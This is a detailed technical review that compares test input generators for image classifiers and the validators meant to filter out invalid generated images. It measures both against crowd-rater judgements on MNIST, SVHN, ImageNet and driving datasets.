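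Finally, the classifiers were old designs, LeNet from 1998 and VGG16 from 2014. If the DeepJanus result carries over, a stronger network tested with the same tools would fail on fewer valid images but about as many invalid ones, so the 10% from the crowd study is more likely too low than too high for a modern classifier. This would be easy to test, since the generators are open source and the raters would only need to look at another thousand pictures.

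## Where validators and raters disagree

Riccio and Tonella ran two automated validators on the same 1,080 failing images that their crowd workers rated: DAIV, the autoencoder-based check of Dola and colleagues, and a similar one called SelfOracle. For MNIST and SVHN, they calibrated DAIV against the same foreign datasets that its developers had used. For ImageNet, which the developers had not tried, they chose CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

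### The same images, judged twice

The 914 images on which both workers agreed fall into four groups, depending on whether the validator accepted the image and whether the workers did. The table gives DAIV's counts, with those for some generators added together.

| Images | Both accepted | Only DAIV accepted | Only workers accepted | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, MNIST | 10 | 18 | 65 | 0 |
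| DLFuzz, MNIST | 40 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| SINVAD, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus, MNIST | 271 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| DeepXplore, SVHN | 21 | 6 | 31 | 10 |
| DeepJanus, SVHN | 0 | 0 | 46 | 30 |
| DLFuzz, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, SVHN | 197 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| All four generators, ImageNet | 64 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 603 | 55 | 216 | 40 |

The disagreement is worst on DeepXplore's MNIST digits. DAIV rejected 65 digits that workers could read and accepted all 18 that they could not read. It agreed with the workers on 10 of 93 images, or 11%.

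These counts add up to 256 images rejected by DAIV, of which the workers also rejected 40 (16%). The workers rejected 95 images in total, so DAIV caught 42% of the images they considered invalid. On MNIST, the workers found all 138 of the images DAIV rejected readable, and DAIV accepted all 19 that the workers rejected.

Thirty of the 40 correct rejections were DeepJanus's black and white house numbers. DAIV rejected all 76 of those images, including 46 valid ones. The other ten were DeepXplore's house numbers. DAIV's verdict on those gave a tester almost no information, because 24% of the 41 images it rejected were invalid, and so were 22% of the 27 it accepted.

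### Accuracy when most images are valid

SelfOracle did somewhat better. Its developers built it to warn when a self-driving car meets unfamiliar conditions. It also trains a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training data, but the decoder outputs a finished picture, and the score is the reconstruction error, the difference between that picture and the original. SelfOracle needs no foreign dataset. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve, to the errors on the training images, and the tester chooses the rate of false alarms. The threshold $\theta$ then solves

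$$\int_{\theta}^{\infty} f(e)\, de = r$$

where $f$ is the fitted curve and $r$ the chosen rate. Riccio and Tonella set $r$ to 0.01%, so about one ordinary image in 10,000 would fail. With such a lenient threshold, SelfOracle rejected 136 of the 914 images, and the workers agreed with 29 of those rejections. It missed 66 of the 95 invalid images.

Riccio and Tonella report "a good match" between the validators and human judgement, with an accuracy of 78%. They define accuracy as the share of images on which the validator and the workers gave the same verdict. The 78% is the average over both validators and all three datasets. SelfOracle's accuracy was 82% and DAIV's was about 75%.

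These figures are correct, but most of the images were valid, so a validator could score well on accuracy just by accepting them. A rule that accepted every image would agree with the workers on 819 of the 914 images, or 90%. Averaged over datasets, as the published figure is, it would score 88%. Both validators agreed with the workers less often than this rule would.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement. It is

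$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of rejection. Full agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. From the published counts, kappa is 0.09 for DAIV and 0.15 for SelfOracle. For comparison, two trained people who judged altered photographs of power lines for *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* reached 0.69. Their pictures and instructions were different, so the gap is only a rough guide to how far the validators fall short.

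Testers would use a validator to filter out invalid images. Before filtering, 10.4% of the failing images were invalid. Removing everything that DAIV rejected lowers the share to 8.4% but also discards 216 of the 819 readable failures (26%). Removing SelfOracle's rejections lowers it to 8.5% and discards 13% of the readable failures.

### Validators that measure distance

Both of these validators depend on an autoencoder, so their disagreement with raters might come from that method. Zhang and colleagues compared DAIV with three validators of other kinds on the 1,000 images their volunteers judged.

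One of the three was PixelCNN++, the pixel-by-pixel model that Dola and colleagues had used as their second check. DeepKNN runs the image through a neural network and measures the distance from its features to those of the $k$-th nearest training image, with $k = 50$ for MNIST and 100 for the driving pictures. An image far from its neighbours counts as invalid. DeepSVDD trains a network $\phi$ to map the training images close to a point $c$, then draws a sphere around them. It rejects an image $x$ if $\|\phi(x) - c\|^2$ exceeds a limit given by the trained sphere. For PixelCNN++ and DeepKNN, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary test images would pass.

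Volunteers rejected 81 of the 500 MNIST images and 125 of the 500 Udacity driving images. The columns on correct rejections show totals across the generators.

| Validator | MNIST accuracy | MNIST rejections that were correct | Udacity accuracy | Udacity rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 51% | 10 of 186 | 60% | 0 of 74 |
| PixelCNN++ | 49% | 51 of 276 | 62% | 75 of 216 |
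| DeepSVDD | 69% | 9 of 94 | 77% | 14 of 20 |
| DeepKNN | 72% | 38 of 133 | 72% | 17 of 47 |
| Accepting everything | 84% | none | 75% | none |

Zhang and colleagues report accuracies of 49% to 77% and recommend the two distance-based validators for complex datasets. Their data support that ranking, but only DeepSVDD on the driving pictures was more accurate than accepting every input. It was better by two percentage points and still missed 111 of the 125 invalid pictures. DeepKNN on MNIST gave the most encouraging result, catching nearly half of the invalid digits. Of the digits it rejected, 29% were invalid, compared with the 16% expected from rejecting digits at random.

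Volunteers could drive using all 74 of the driving pictures that DAIV rejected, and DAIV accepted all 125 that the volunteers rejected. Of those 125, 100 were blurred road scenes generated by SINVAD, and the volunteers rejected every picture SINVAD produced. DeepSVDD also accepted all 100, and DeepKNN accepted 99.

PixelCNN++ was the only validator to catch many of the blurred roads, rejecting 75. It also rejected all 100 of DLFuzz's road pictures, though the volunteers accepted every one.

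### What the models react to

Riccio and Tonella trace the disagreement to what each judge looks at: people look for meaning, while the validators respond to low-level features such as the shade of the background. A worked example shows how far DAIV's narrow margin for black backgrounds can distort its verdict. If the decoder expects pixel $j$ to have the value $\mu_j$ with a margin of $\sigma_j$, and the margins follow a normal distribution, the score is, apart from a constant,

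$$\log p(x) = -\sum_j \left[ \log \sigma_j + \frac{(x_j - \mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} \right]$$

The validator adds up a penalty over all pixels, and the same deviation is penalised more where the decoder's margin is smaller. With invented values for an MNIST digit, the margin might be 0.02 in the black background, on a scale from 0 to 1. Faint noise of 0.04 then adds 2 units per pixel, or 1,200 units over 600 background pixels. Along the strokes, where handwriting varies, the margin might be 0.3. Erasing 50 stroke pixels that the decoder predicted would be bright, a change of 0.9 each, adds 4.5 units per pixel, or 225 in total. The validator would therefore rate the image with erased strokes as more valid than a clear digit on a slightly grey background, even though half of the digit may be missing.

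This fits most of the counts. DLFuzz adds faint noise, and DAIV rejected 59 of its digits that the workers accepted. Zhang's volunteers rejected 20 of the digits that DeepXplore made with its blackout setting, and DAIV accepted all 20. A digit with pieces missing is still mostly black background, which is normal in the images the model learned from. This may also explain why DAIV accepted DeepXplore's unreadable digits in the crowd study, since some of those were almost completely black.

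Validators readily accept images from generative models for a related reason. An autoencoder generates SINVAD's digits and road scenes, and DAIV scores an image highly when an autoencoder can rebuild it. Smooth, blurred images are the easiest to rebuild. Riccio and Tonella call it unsurprising that validators accept the output of generators that have also learned the training distribution.

On ImageNet, both validators accepted all 80 images, including the six that both workers had rejected. The training photographs contain so many textures and shapes that the autoencoders learned to reconstruct nearly anything, including many of the celebrity faces that were meant to be unlike the training data. The scores for faces and for ImageNet photographs overlapped so much that no DAIV threshold separated them well.

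DAIV's developers judge validity by similarity to the training data, and by that standard many of the 216 rejections of readable images are correct. That doesn't help a tester with the 55 invalid images that DAIV accepted, or with the blurred roads.

### Training a validator on human verdicts

Riccio and Tonella suggested building human judgements into the validator. In 2026, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues did this in *DEEPNAQQAL*. Their validator, DeepNaqqal, is an image classifier trained on images that people have judged valid or invalid. They started from VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet photographs, kept its weights fixed and trained only the new final layers.

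Maryam and colleagues took their training images for MNIST and SVHN, along with the workers' verdicts, from the 2022 crowd study. That study had only 80 ImageNet images, so they generated 480 and had 96 new workers judge them. Invalid images were rare, so they also made slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies of the scarce kinds, keeping a copy only if the classifier under test still misclassified it. They trained on 70% of the images, tested on the rest and averaged the results over seven runs.

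The comparison included DeepSVDD and three models that take images and text: the open-source LLaVA and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. These three received a written definition of validity and one image, with no examples. The table gives the share of test images on which each validator agreed with the workers. The last row is calculated from the workers' verdicts in the 2022 study.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
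|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| Accepting everything | 96.0% | 80.9% | not known |

DeepNaqqal came first on every dataset, and on MNIST and SVHN it is the only validator in the table that beats accepting everything. Its lead over that rule is 2 points on MNIST and 5 on SVHN, much less than the 14-point lead over the next-best validator on MNIST that Maryam and colleagues emphasise. For ImageNet, the share of valid images is probably close to DAIV's 94.7%, because DAIV had accepted every ImageNet picture in the earlier study. If it did so again, DeepNaqqal's real lead there is between 1 and 2 points. (On SVHN, the paper's text gives the lead over DeepSVDD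 as up to 0.8%, but its own table shows 6.7 points.)

The picture-and-text models agreed with the workers inconsistently. GPT-5.1 matched them on 85% of DeepXplore's MNIST digits, compared with 11% for DAIV, but on only 26% of DLFuzz's. Workers had accepted all 99 of those DLFuzz digits, so GPT-5.1 must have rejected about 73 readable ones. Maryam and colleagues suspect the cause is that such datasets are rare in the models' training data. Another possibility is that GPT-5.1 was judging realism, and took visible noise as a sign that the picture was not a genuine handwritten digit. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

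### Unseen generators, hard cases and a single seed class

Testers often want to check a generator that nobody has rated yet. To imitate this, Maryam and colleagues left out one generator at a time, trained DeepNaqqal on the others and tested it on the one left out. On average, it agreed with human raters on 96.0% of inputs for MNIST, 81.9% for SVHN and 92.9% for ImageNet. They describe this as the most stable result of any validator, and it is more even than the others. But accepting every input would agree with raters about as often on MNIST (95.9%) and SVHN (81.0%), and DAIV scored slightly higher on ImageNet (93.9%).

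DeepNaqqal's average accuracy on SVHN combines gains on some generators with losses on others. It beat the accept-everything rule on DeepJanus (74% against 61%) and DeepXplore (87% against 76%), the two generators with many invalid or doubtful house numbers. It lost on DLFuzz (85% against 96%) and SINVAD (83% against 91%), where it must have rejected many readable ones. This could still be a fair trade for a team that especially wants to avoid false failures, a preference that accuracy doesn't take into account.

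Its performance with little training data needs the same caution. With a tenth of the training images, the VGG16 version lost only 1.4 points on MNIST and 3.3 on SVHN, but on both datasets it then scored less than 2 points higher than a validator that accepts every input.

SINVAD's ImageNet pictures were the hardest. DeepNaqqal reached 86% when it had trained on other pictures from the same generator and 77% when it had not, the same as DAIV and LLaVA. These pictures have realistic textures that do not form an object. DeepNaqqal's frozen layers came from a network trained to recognise ImageNet textures and shapes, so they may respond to these pictures much as they would to photographs.

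The 2022 study discarded images on which its two workers disagreed, which removed some of the hardest cases. The accuracies measured on its images, for both DAIV and DeepNaqqal, therefore cover only images that people found easy to judge. In actual use, a validator would also have to judge the harder ones.

The single starting class for each dataset (5 for the digits, pizza for ImageNet) matters more for DeepNaqqal than for DAIV or SelfOracle, which were trained on all ten digits. A network trained on altered 5s could learn to recognize damaged 5s but not unreadable 7s. Leaving out one generator at a time cannot reveal this, because every generator started from the same class. Zhang and colleagues used random seed images, so their 500 MNIST images and the volunteers' judgments of them would make a useful test of DeepNaqqal.

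### Asking a person when the model is unsure

HiL-TV, the validator in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), combines a classifier with human labelling. It compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, from the average difference between pixels to the similarity of the features that a trained network extracts. A simple classifier, such as a random forest, learns from a small labelled sample which combinations of measures indicate a valid pair. It then classifies the remaining pairs and keeps the verdicts whose confidence reaches a threshold. When no remaining pair reaches it, a person labels a random batch of those pairs and the classifier trains again. This repeats until every pair has a label.

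The developers tested it on 6,493 pairs of power-line photographs, altered to show rain, fog or snow, and 1,574 pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures. These experiments used the stored labels in place of a person.

| Dataset | Pairs that were valid | Accuracy | Share labelled by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 54.2% | 96% | 19.5% |
| Power lines | 54.2% | 99% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 96% | 48.8% |
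| CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 99% | 82.1% |

The accuracy includes the pairs that the person labelled, which are correct by construction. Without those pairs, the classifier was right about 95% of the time in the first row and 92% in the third. This is a large gain on the power lines, where accepting everything would score 54%. The classifier also saves labour, since the person looks at only a fifth of the pictures.

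HiL-TV checks for something slightly different from DAIV or DeepNaqqal. A power-line pair is valid only if the altered picture keeps any defect in the original, such as a cracked insulator, and adds none. A CIFAR-10 pair is valid if people gave both pictures the same label, car or not-car. By this standard a clear 6 made from a 5 would be invalid, so HiL-TV comes closer to checking whether a change preserves the label. It doesn't work on pictures with no original to compare with, such as those made from a written prompt.

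The developers also tested how well each of the 13 measures alone correlated with the human labels. The reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, which SelfOracle uses, had almost no correlation with them (0.02 on the power lines and -0.09 on CIFAR-10). The best measure on the power lines, a comparison of network features, reached 0.78. The developers suspect that the autoencoder did badly because they had not adapted its design to each dataset. If they are right, anyone who uses such a validator on a new dataset has to tune it first, and needs human labels to check whether the tuning worked.

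### The 42%, the 16% and the 10%

Three published figures for the share of invalid inputs now stand side by side. Dola and colleagues reported 42%. Riccio and Tonella's abstract says that 84% of generated inputs were valid according to automated validators, which leaves 16%. Their workers rejected 10% of the images on which they agreed. (About 16% of the workers' individual answers were also "invalid", but that is a coincidence.)

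Much of the gap between 42% and 16% comes from which tools were tested. Dola and colleagues included DeepConcolic, and DAIV rejected every input that DeepConcolic generated. If their average gives equal weight to DeepConcolic, DLFuzz and DeepXplore's three settings, the other four average about 28%. In the crowd study, which left out DeepConcolic, DAIV rejected 27% of the 1,080 images.

The 16% is lower than that partly because it averages DAIV with the more lenient SelfOracle and gives the three datasets equal weight. The 80 ImageNet pictures, all of which the validators accepted, count as much as the 500 MNIST digits. If every image counts equally, the two validators together rejected 22%.

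The rest of the variation comes from the choice of judge. On the same 914 images, DAIV rejected 28%, SelfOracle 15% and the workers 10%. The figures can vary widely even for a single generator and dataset. The table gives the share of DLFuzz's MNIST images that each judge rejected.

| Experiment | Judge | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dola and colleagues | DAIV | under 1% to 46%, depending on the network |
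| Dola and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 100% |
| Riccio and Tonella | DAIV | 63% |
| Riccio and Tonella | SelfOracle | 15% |
| Riccio and Tonella | crowd workers | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DAIV | 74% |
| Zhang and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepKNN | 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSVDD | 9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | volunteers | 8% |

(Riccio and Tonella's two tables conflict slightly here. One has SelfOracle rejecting 15 of the 100 images, and the other has it accepting all 99 on which the workers agreed.)

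DAIV's results alone range from under 1% to 74%, so the tested network and the search settings matter as much as the choice of validator or rater. Human verdicts vary less for DLFuzz, but they also change with the settings. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, the rise to 80% came from changing how far the latent vectors may stray from typical values. The best value for this limit was about the same for CIFAR-10 and slightly lower for FashionMNIST.

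A validator and human raters may reject similar numbers of images without rejecting the same ones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, DAIV rejected 260 of the 1,000 images and the volunteers rejected 206, but only ten images were in both groups. If DAIV had rejected the same number of images from each dataset at random, the overlap would have been about 49.

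## Recounting the failures: which tools keep their advantage

None of these figures accounts for label changes. Raters accept a clear 1 made from a 5 as valid, and a validator probably will too, even if the network correctly outputs 1. Riccio and Tonella could check for this because their crowd workers identified the digit or object in each image. Every search started from a 5 or a pizza, so a valid image kept its label if the workers still saw what the search had started from.

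Averaged across tools, 79% of valid images kept their label on MNIST, 93% on ImageNet and 38% on SVHN. On SVHN, the figure was only 9% for both SINVAD and DeepJanus.

### True failures per 100 reported

If $v$ is the share of failing images that raters found valid and $\ell$ is the share of those that kept their label, the number of true failures in every 100 reported is

$$t = 100 \times v \times \ell$$

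The table gives $v \times \ell$ for each tool and dataset, followed by $t$.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% × 92%: 75 | 77% × 79%: 61 | 90% × 94%: 85 |
| DLFuzz | 100% × 99%: 99 | 96% × 50%: 48 | 100% × 95%: 95 |
| SINVAD | 100% × 58%: 58 | 90% × 9%: 8 | 60% × 83%: 50 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% × 54%: 53 | 81% × 46%: 37 | 100% × 100%: 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100% × 93%: 93 | 61% × 9%: 5 | not run |

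These products are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages and cover only the images on which both workers agreed about validity. For SVHN, this excludes 24 to 32 of each tool's 100 images.

The published percentages imply that about 537 of the 914 agreed images (59%) were true failures. Of the other 377, the workers rejected 95 as invalid, and the remaining 282 were valid but no longer had the seed's label. So even a validator that always matched the workers would remove only about a quarter of the false failures, because it would accept a well-formed 1 even if the seed showed a different digit. The network may have misclassified some of the 282 even by their new labels, but the published percentages don't separate those cases.

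### Three rankings of the same tools

To pick the best generator, a tester could rank them by DAIV's verdicts, by the raters' verdicts on validity, or by true failures. The table gives each tool's place, and "1=" marks a tie for first.

| Generator | SVHN, DAIV | SVHN, raters | SVHN, true failures | MNIST, DAIV | MNIST, raters | MNIST, true failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
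| DLFuzz | 1= | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1= | 1 |
| SINVAD | 1= | 2 | 4 | 1= | 1= | 4 |
| Feature Perturbations | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepJanus | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1= | 1= | 2 |

On SVHN, SINVAD falls from joint first under DAIV to fourth, and DeepXplore rises from fourth to first. On MNIST, SINVAD again falls from joint first to fourth, while DLFuzz rises from fourth to first, Feature Perturbations drops from third to last, and DeepXplore rises from last to third. ImageNet has no such reversals, because DAIV accepted every image from all four tools. Feature Perturbations comes first there, but it leads DLFuzz by only one image out of 20.

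SINVAD clearly falls on SVHN, where only about 6 of its 74 agreed images were true failures, compared with 41 of 68 for DeepXplore. DeepXplore's first place is much less certain, since DLFuzz had about 35 true failures in 73 images and the difference is not statistically significant. Riccio and Tonella found DeepXplore significantly better at preserving labels, but it also produced more unreadable house numbers, which offsets part of that advantage. Workers also disagreed on 32 of DeepXplore's images, the most for any tool. If the images discarded for disagreement counted against each tool, DeepXplore would lead DLFuzz by 41 true failures to about 35.

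DLFuzz's 50% on SVHN is puzzling. The tool adds faint noise, which should leave a 5 looking like a 5, and on MNIST it did so 98 times in 99. Workers may have misread some of the house numbers for reasons unrelated to the noise. The surveys included no unaltered house numbers to check this against, so the SVHN figures may be too low for every tool. SINVAD would still compare badly, because people rating the same kind of picture recognised the 5 far more often in images from three other tools.

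### Why labels change in latent space

SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, which search inside a generative model, each lost far more images to changed labels than to invalidity. Together they produced about 178 valid images with a changed label and 26 invalid ones. For DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which change pixels, the numbers were about 55 and 39.

SINVAD's developers have explained why this should happen. Kang, Feldt and Yoo, in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, a 2024 extension of their original SINVAD paper, point out that a search through all possible pixel patterns can fool a network without changing what the picture shows. A search restricted to realistic pictures can't use such shortcuts. Let $N$ be the network's label for a picture and $O$ the label a person would give it. If the network is right about both the seed $i_0$ and the new picture $i$, then

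$$N(i) \neq N(i_0) \implies O(i) \neq O(i_0)$$

SINVAD accepts a picture only when the network's label changes. If the network is right about almost every realistic picture, almost every picture that SINVAD accepts must have changed its true label or become ambiguous. Pixel tools can find valid failures more easily because they can produce unrealistic pictures. A 5 with odd noise on it is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may misread it even though people still see a 5.

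Kang and colleagues tested this with more than 500 crowd workers. They took 100 seed images from each of two datasets, MNIST and EMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten letters. From each seed they made three new images, one with SINVAD and two with standard adversarial attacks, FGSM and C&W, which alter pixels. All three images lay on the network's boundary between the same two classes, such as 7 and 9. Workers rated from one to five how much each image looked like each class, and the researchers calculated

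$$\text{confusion score} = 5 - |\text{target score} - \text{source score}|$$

where the source is the seed's class and the target is the other one. An image that a worker rates 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" scores 1, and an image rated 3 for both scores 5.

SINVAD's images had the highest confusion scores on both datasets. The difference from FGSM was statistically significant, but the effect was small to medium, so many images did not follow this tendency. SINVAD's images also leaned less towards the seed's class. Kang and colleagues count this as a success because it suggests that SINVAD searches among pictures that resemble real ones. But the same result means that the images often no longer clearly belong to the seed's class, which helps explain the tool's low number of true failures.

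The argument assumes an accurate network. On a harder task, where the network makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, a latent search should find true failures before it has to change the object. This fits the results for Feature Perturbations, which kept the label of all 20 of its pizzas but only 54% of its valid MNIST digits and 46% of its valid house numbers. Dunn and colleagues, who developed it, had reported about 80% in earlier experiments. That figure held up on ImageNet, which they used in 2021, but not on digits. They add that tighter limits on the size of the changes can raise the share of tests that keep their label, but require more computation for each test.

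Another experiment casts some doubt on the perfect score for pizzas. Maryam and colleagues searched the same type of image generator, BigGAN, also starting from pizzas. Only 36 of 77 valid images kept the label with small steps, and 44 of 86 did with large steps. Their method altered the generator's input vector, while Feature Perturbations alters the generator's inner layers with the class held fixed. They also used a different classifier. The survey design may also have affected the results. Riccio and Tonella's survey listed only the expected class and the network's answer, while Maryam and colleagues listed the expected class and eight others that their network often output. A worker who sees something between a pizza and another dish is less likely to choose "pizza" when the other dish is on the list.

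DeepJanus does not use latent search, but its inputs can also lose their labels. It kept the label on 93% of its valid MNIST digits but on only 9% of its valid house numbers. Its tracings of colour photographs are crude, so small changes to them may be enough to make people see another digit.

### Purity and novelty

The recount measures how pure each tool's output is. Because Riccio and Tonella set no time limit, a tool that needed a day for 100 images counts the same as one that needed a minute. The number of true failures a tester gets per hour also depends on speed:

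$$\text{true failures per hour} = r \times v \times \ell$$

where $r$ is the number of failures of any kind that the tool reports per hour. On SVHN, SINVAD would have to report failures more than seven times as fast as DeepXplore to find as many true ones. Even then somebody would have to look at about 12 images for each true failure, compared with fewer than two for DeepXplore.

A tool that finds failures faster can still find fewer valid ones. Maryam and colleagues gave each of three generative models 100 starting attempts and the same maximum number of search rounds per starting image. On SVHN with large steps, the diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, produced 95 failures in an average of 13 rounds each. The GAN, the type of model that Feature Perturbations uses, produced 83 in an average of 39. But only 4 of the diffusion model's failures were valid and kept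 their label, compared with 15 of the GAN's. *DiffGAN* (2024) also used a fixed budget, comparing how many valid failure-triggering inputs its own tool and an earlier one, DRFuzz, produced in two hours.

A more serious objection is that ranking tools by purity favors those that find the least interesting failures. On MNIST, 99 of every 100 failures DLFuzz finds are true because it hardly changes the picture, but they all show the tester much the same thing, that certain patterns of faint noise can mislead the network. Dunn and colleagues argue more generally that if a test may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, it can only reveal that the network breaks one rule, namely that changes smaller than $\epsilon$ should not affect the answer. It can't reveal that a network tells castles from palaces by the weather, because changing the sky takes more than $\epsilon$. Riccio and Tonella, whose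 data put DLFuzz first, agree that pixel tools add little new information and consider them more relevant to security testing, where an attacker might add such noise.

This objection is strong, but it depends on the new pictures keeping their labels. On MNIST, a tester who uses SINVAD has to look at about two images to find one true failure, and that failure may involve a shape of 5 that no pixel tool would have produced. That would be worthwhile for anyone who cares about unusual handwriting. On SVHN, the tester has to look at 12 images for each true failure, which is much harder to justify. Whether SINVAD's six true failures there are more useful than DLFuzz's 35 depends on how varied each set is, and Riccio and Tonella did not measure that. They suggest using the valid, label-preserving images from their experiment to compare the tools on diversity next.

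They also propose combining the two approaches. A latent tool would produce new pictures, a validator would remove the invalid ones, and a pixel tool would add faint noise to the rest until the network failed. This could avoid much of the label problem, because the latent tool would no longer have to search for pictures that change the network's answer. The failures would still come from noise, but on a wider range of pictures. Only the latent tool would find that a network misreads an unusually shaped 5 without any noise.

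### The tools' own claims

No published study seems to have recounted the failures in a tool's original comparison after removing the invalid and relabelled images. Dola and colleagues came closest by recounting coverage, but they used validators instead of raters and did not check labels. Riccio and Tonella generated new images with a modified DeepXplore and classifiers they chose themselves, so their results can't directly confirm or refute the numbers in the original papers.

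The shares from the recount allow a rough estimate for DLFuzz. The DLFuzz paper reports 47 failing inputs on one MNIST network, compared with 20 for DeepXplore, a ratio of 2.4. If the shares applied there, about 47 of DLFuzz's failures and 15 of DeepXplore's would be true failures, and the ratio would rise to 3.1. On the ImageNet network with the largest reported gain, 89 failures against 13, the ratio would rise from 6.8 to 7.7. DLFuzz would therefore keep its advantage on both datasets after a check for validity and labels. It might not keep it on SVHN, which the paper did not test. The recount also does not correct for the claim's other weakness, which is that DLFuzz can report several altered versions of the same seed.

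The other developers' claims are harder to check by recounting because they depended less on the number of failures. Dunn and colleagues claimed to find faults that pixel-limited methods miss, and a few true failures are enough to support that. Kang and colleagues claimed that SINVAD's images look plausible, which raters in the crowd study confirmed for digits but not for ImageNet. DeepJanus's developers claimed that its failures were more varied and more realistic than DLFuzz's. DLFuzz found slightly more true failures on MNIST, 99 against 93, but that doesn't affect either claim.

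Some recent comparisons still count failures without asking people what the pictures show. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared SINVAD and DeepHunter with DeepFault and AdvGAN, using 1,000 seeds per dataset and repeating each experiment ten times. They criticise earlier work for neglecting the quality of generated images, but their own four metrics are all automatic: two success rates for causing failures, a score from a trained network for how similar the altered picture is to the original, and the size of the change. The similarity score may penalise a heavily altered picture, but it doesn't show whether a person would still give the picture its old label. If SINVAD turned a 5 into a clear 1, both success rates would rise even if the network correctly classified the picture as a 1.

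## Experiments that count only valid failures

The experiments in this section use a stricter comparison, counting a failing input only after a validator or a person has accepted it as valid. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* divides the evaluation of generators into seven aspects and lists error detection and input validity separately. A tool can then have a high error count and a mediocre validity rate, and readers have to work out how many of the errors came from valid inputs.

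These experiments can also find valid failures that a recount of finished images can't. A recount only removes images, but a search that rejects an image can continue from it and may reach a valid failure a few steps later.

### Adding DAIV's score to DeepXplore's objective

DeepXplore changes pixels to increase an objective that rewards disagreement between networks and the activation of new neurons. Dola and colleagues added a third reward, the reconstruction probability that DAIV computes:

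$$\text{obj}(x) = \text{obj}_1(x) + \lambda\, p(x)$$

Here $\text{obj}_1$ is DeepXplore's own objective, $p(x)$ is the probability that the autoencoder assigns to the picture, and $\lambda$ is a weight. At each step, the program calculates how each pixel affects the sum, applies DeepXplore's rule for the chosen setting and changes the pixels accordingly. It keeps the picture only if the networks disagree about it and $p(x) \geq \alpha$, DAIV's threshold. Otherwise it takes another step, up to 30 per seed.

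With $\lambda = 0$, DAIV has no effect until the acceptance test. With a very large $\lambda$, the search would mostly make the picture more typical and would seldom cause an error. Dola and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the best, but left DeepXplore's own weights fixed, which probably favours the new version slightly.

They compared it with a version of DeepXplore that added only the acceptance test, so pictures that DAIV rejected didn't count for either version. Both started from the same 200 seeds per dataset.

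| Networks under test | Disagreements found, test only | Accepted, test only | Disagreements found, score added | Accepted, score added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 52 neurons | 1,832 | 1 | 882 | 29 |
| MNIST, 148 neurons | 1,812 | 3 | 413 | 54 |
| MNIST, 268 neurons | 1,587 | 3 | 200 | 56 |
| MNIST, 1,300 neurons | 375 | 29 | 52 | 52 |
| SVHN, four networks together | 633 | 85 | 303 | 141 |

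Dola and colleagues report 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, and say the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. Their results table gives slightly different figures: 5.3 times, 1.7 times, and a fall from 5.6 minutes to 2.2. The autoencoder slows each step, and the total running time rose on five of the eight networks, but the time per accepted test fell on seven.

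Most of the MNIST gain comes from the three smaller networks, where the total number of accepted tests rose from 7 to 139. Without the added score, DAIV accepted only one of the 1,832 disagreements DeepXplore found on the smallest network. On the largest network, where DAIV rejected a smaller share of tests, the number accepted less than doubled.

DAIV both guided the search and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a search can raise DAIV's score while still making the networks disagree. It doesn't show that people would find the pictures easier to read, and they may not, since DAIV's classifications of DeepXplore's digits usually differed from the crowd workers'. If a faintly grey background lowers the score more than a missing stroke does, a search that tries to raise the score will clean up the background first.

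When a validator runs inside the search loop, its mistakes can also go unnoticed. If it wrongly rejects a valid failure, the search moves on and no one sees the image. Without the validator in the loop, a human rater could still have judged the image valid after the run.

### Letting people judge the result

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of weighted sum but had people judge the new images. For each pairing of generator and dataset, they chose the validator that had agreed best with their volunteers in the first round and added its score to the objective with a fixed weight of 0.01. For DeepKNN and DeepSVDD, the score was the negative of the distance from the training data, so that the search would try to reduce that distance. An image again had to fool the network and pass the validator.

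The method needs a generator that follows gradients, which ruled out SINVAD, the generator that produced most of the images the volunteers had rejected. The table shows what share of the images from the same 100 seeds the volunteers judged valid.

| Generator and setting | Validator added for MNIST | MNIST before | MNIST after | Udacity before | Udacity after, with DeepSVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
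| DeepXplore, occlusion | DeepKNN | 96% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepXplore, light | DeepSVDD | 99% | 99% | 75% | 85% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | DAIV | 80% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| DLFuzz | DeepKNN | 92% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

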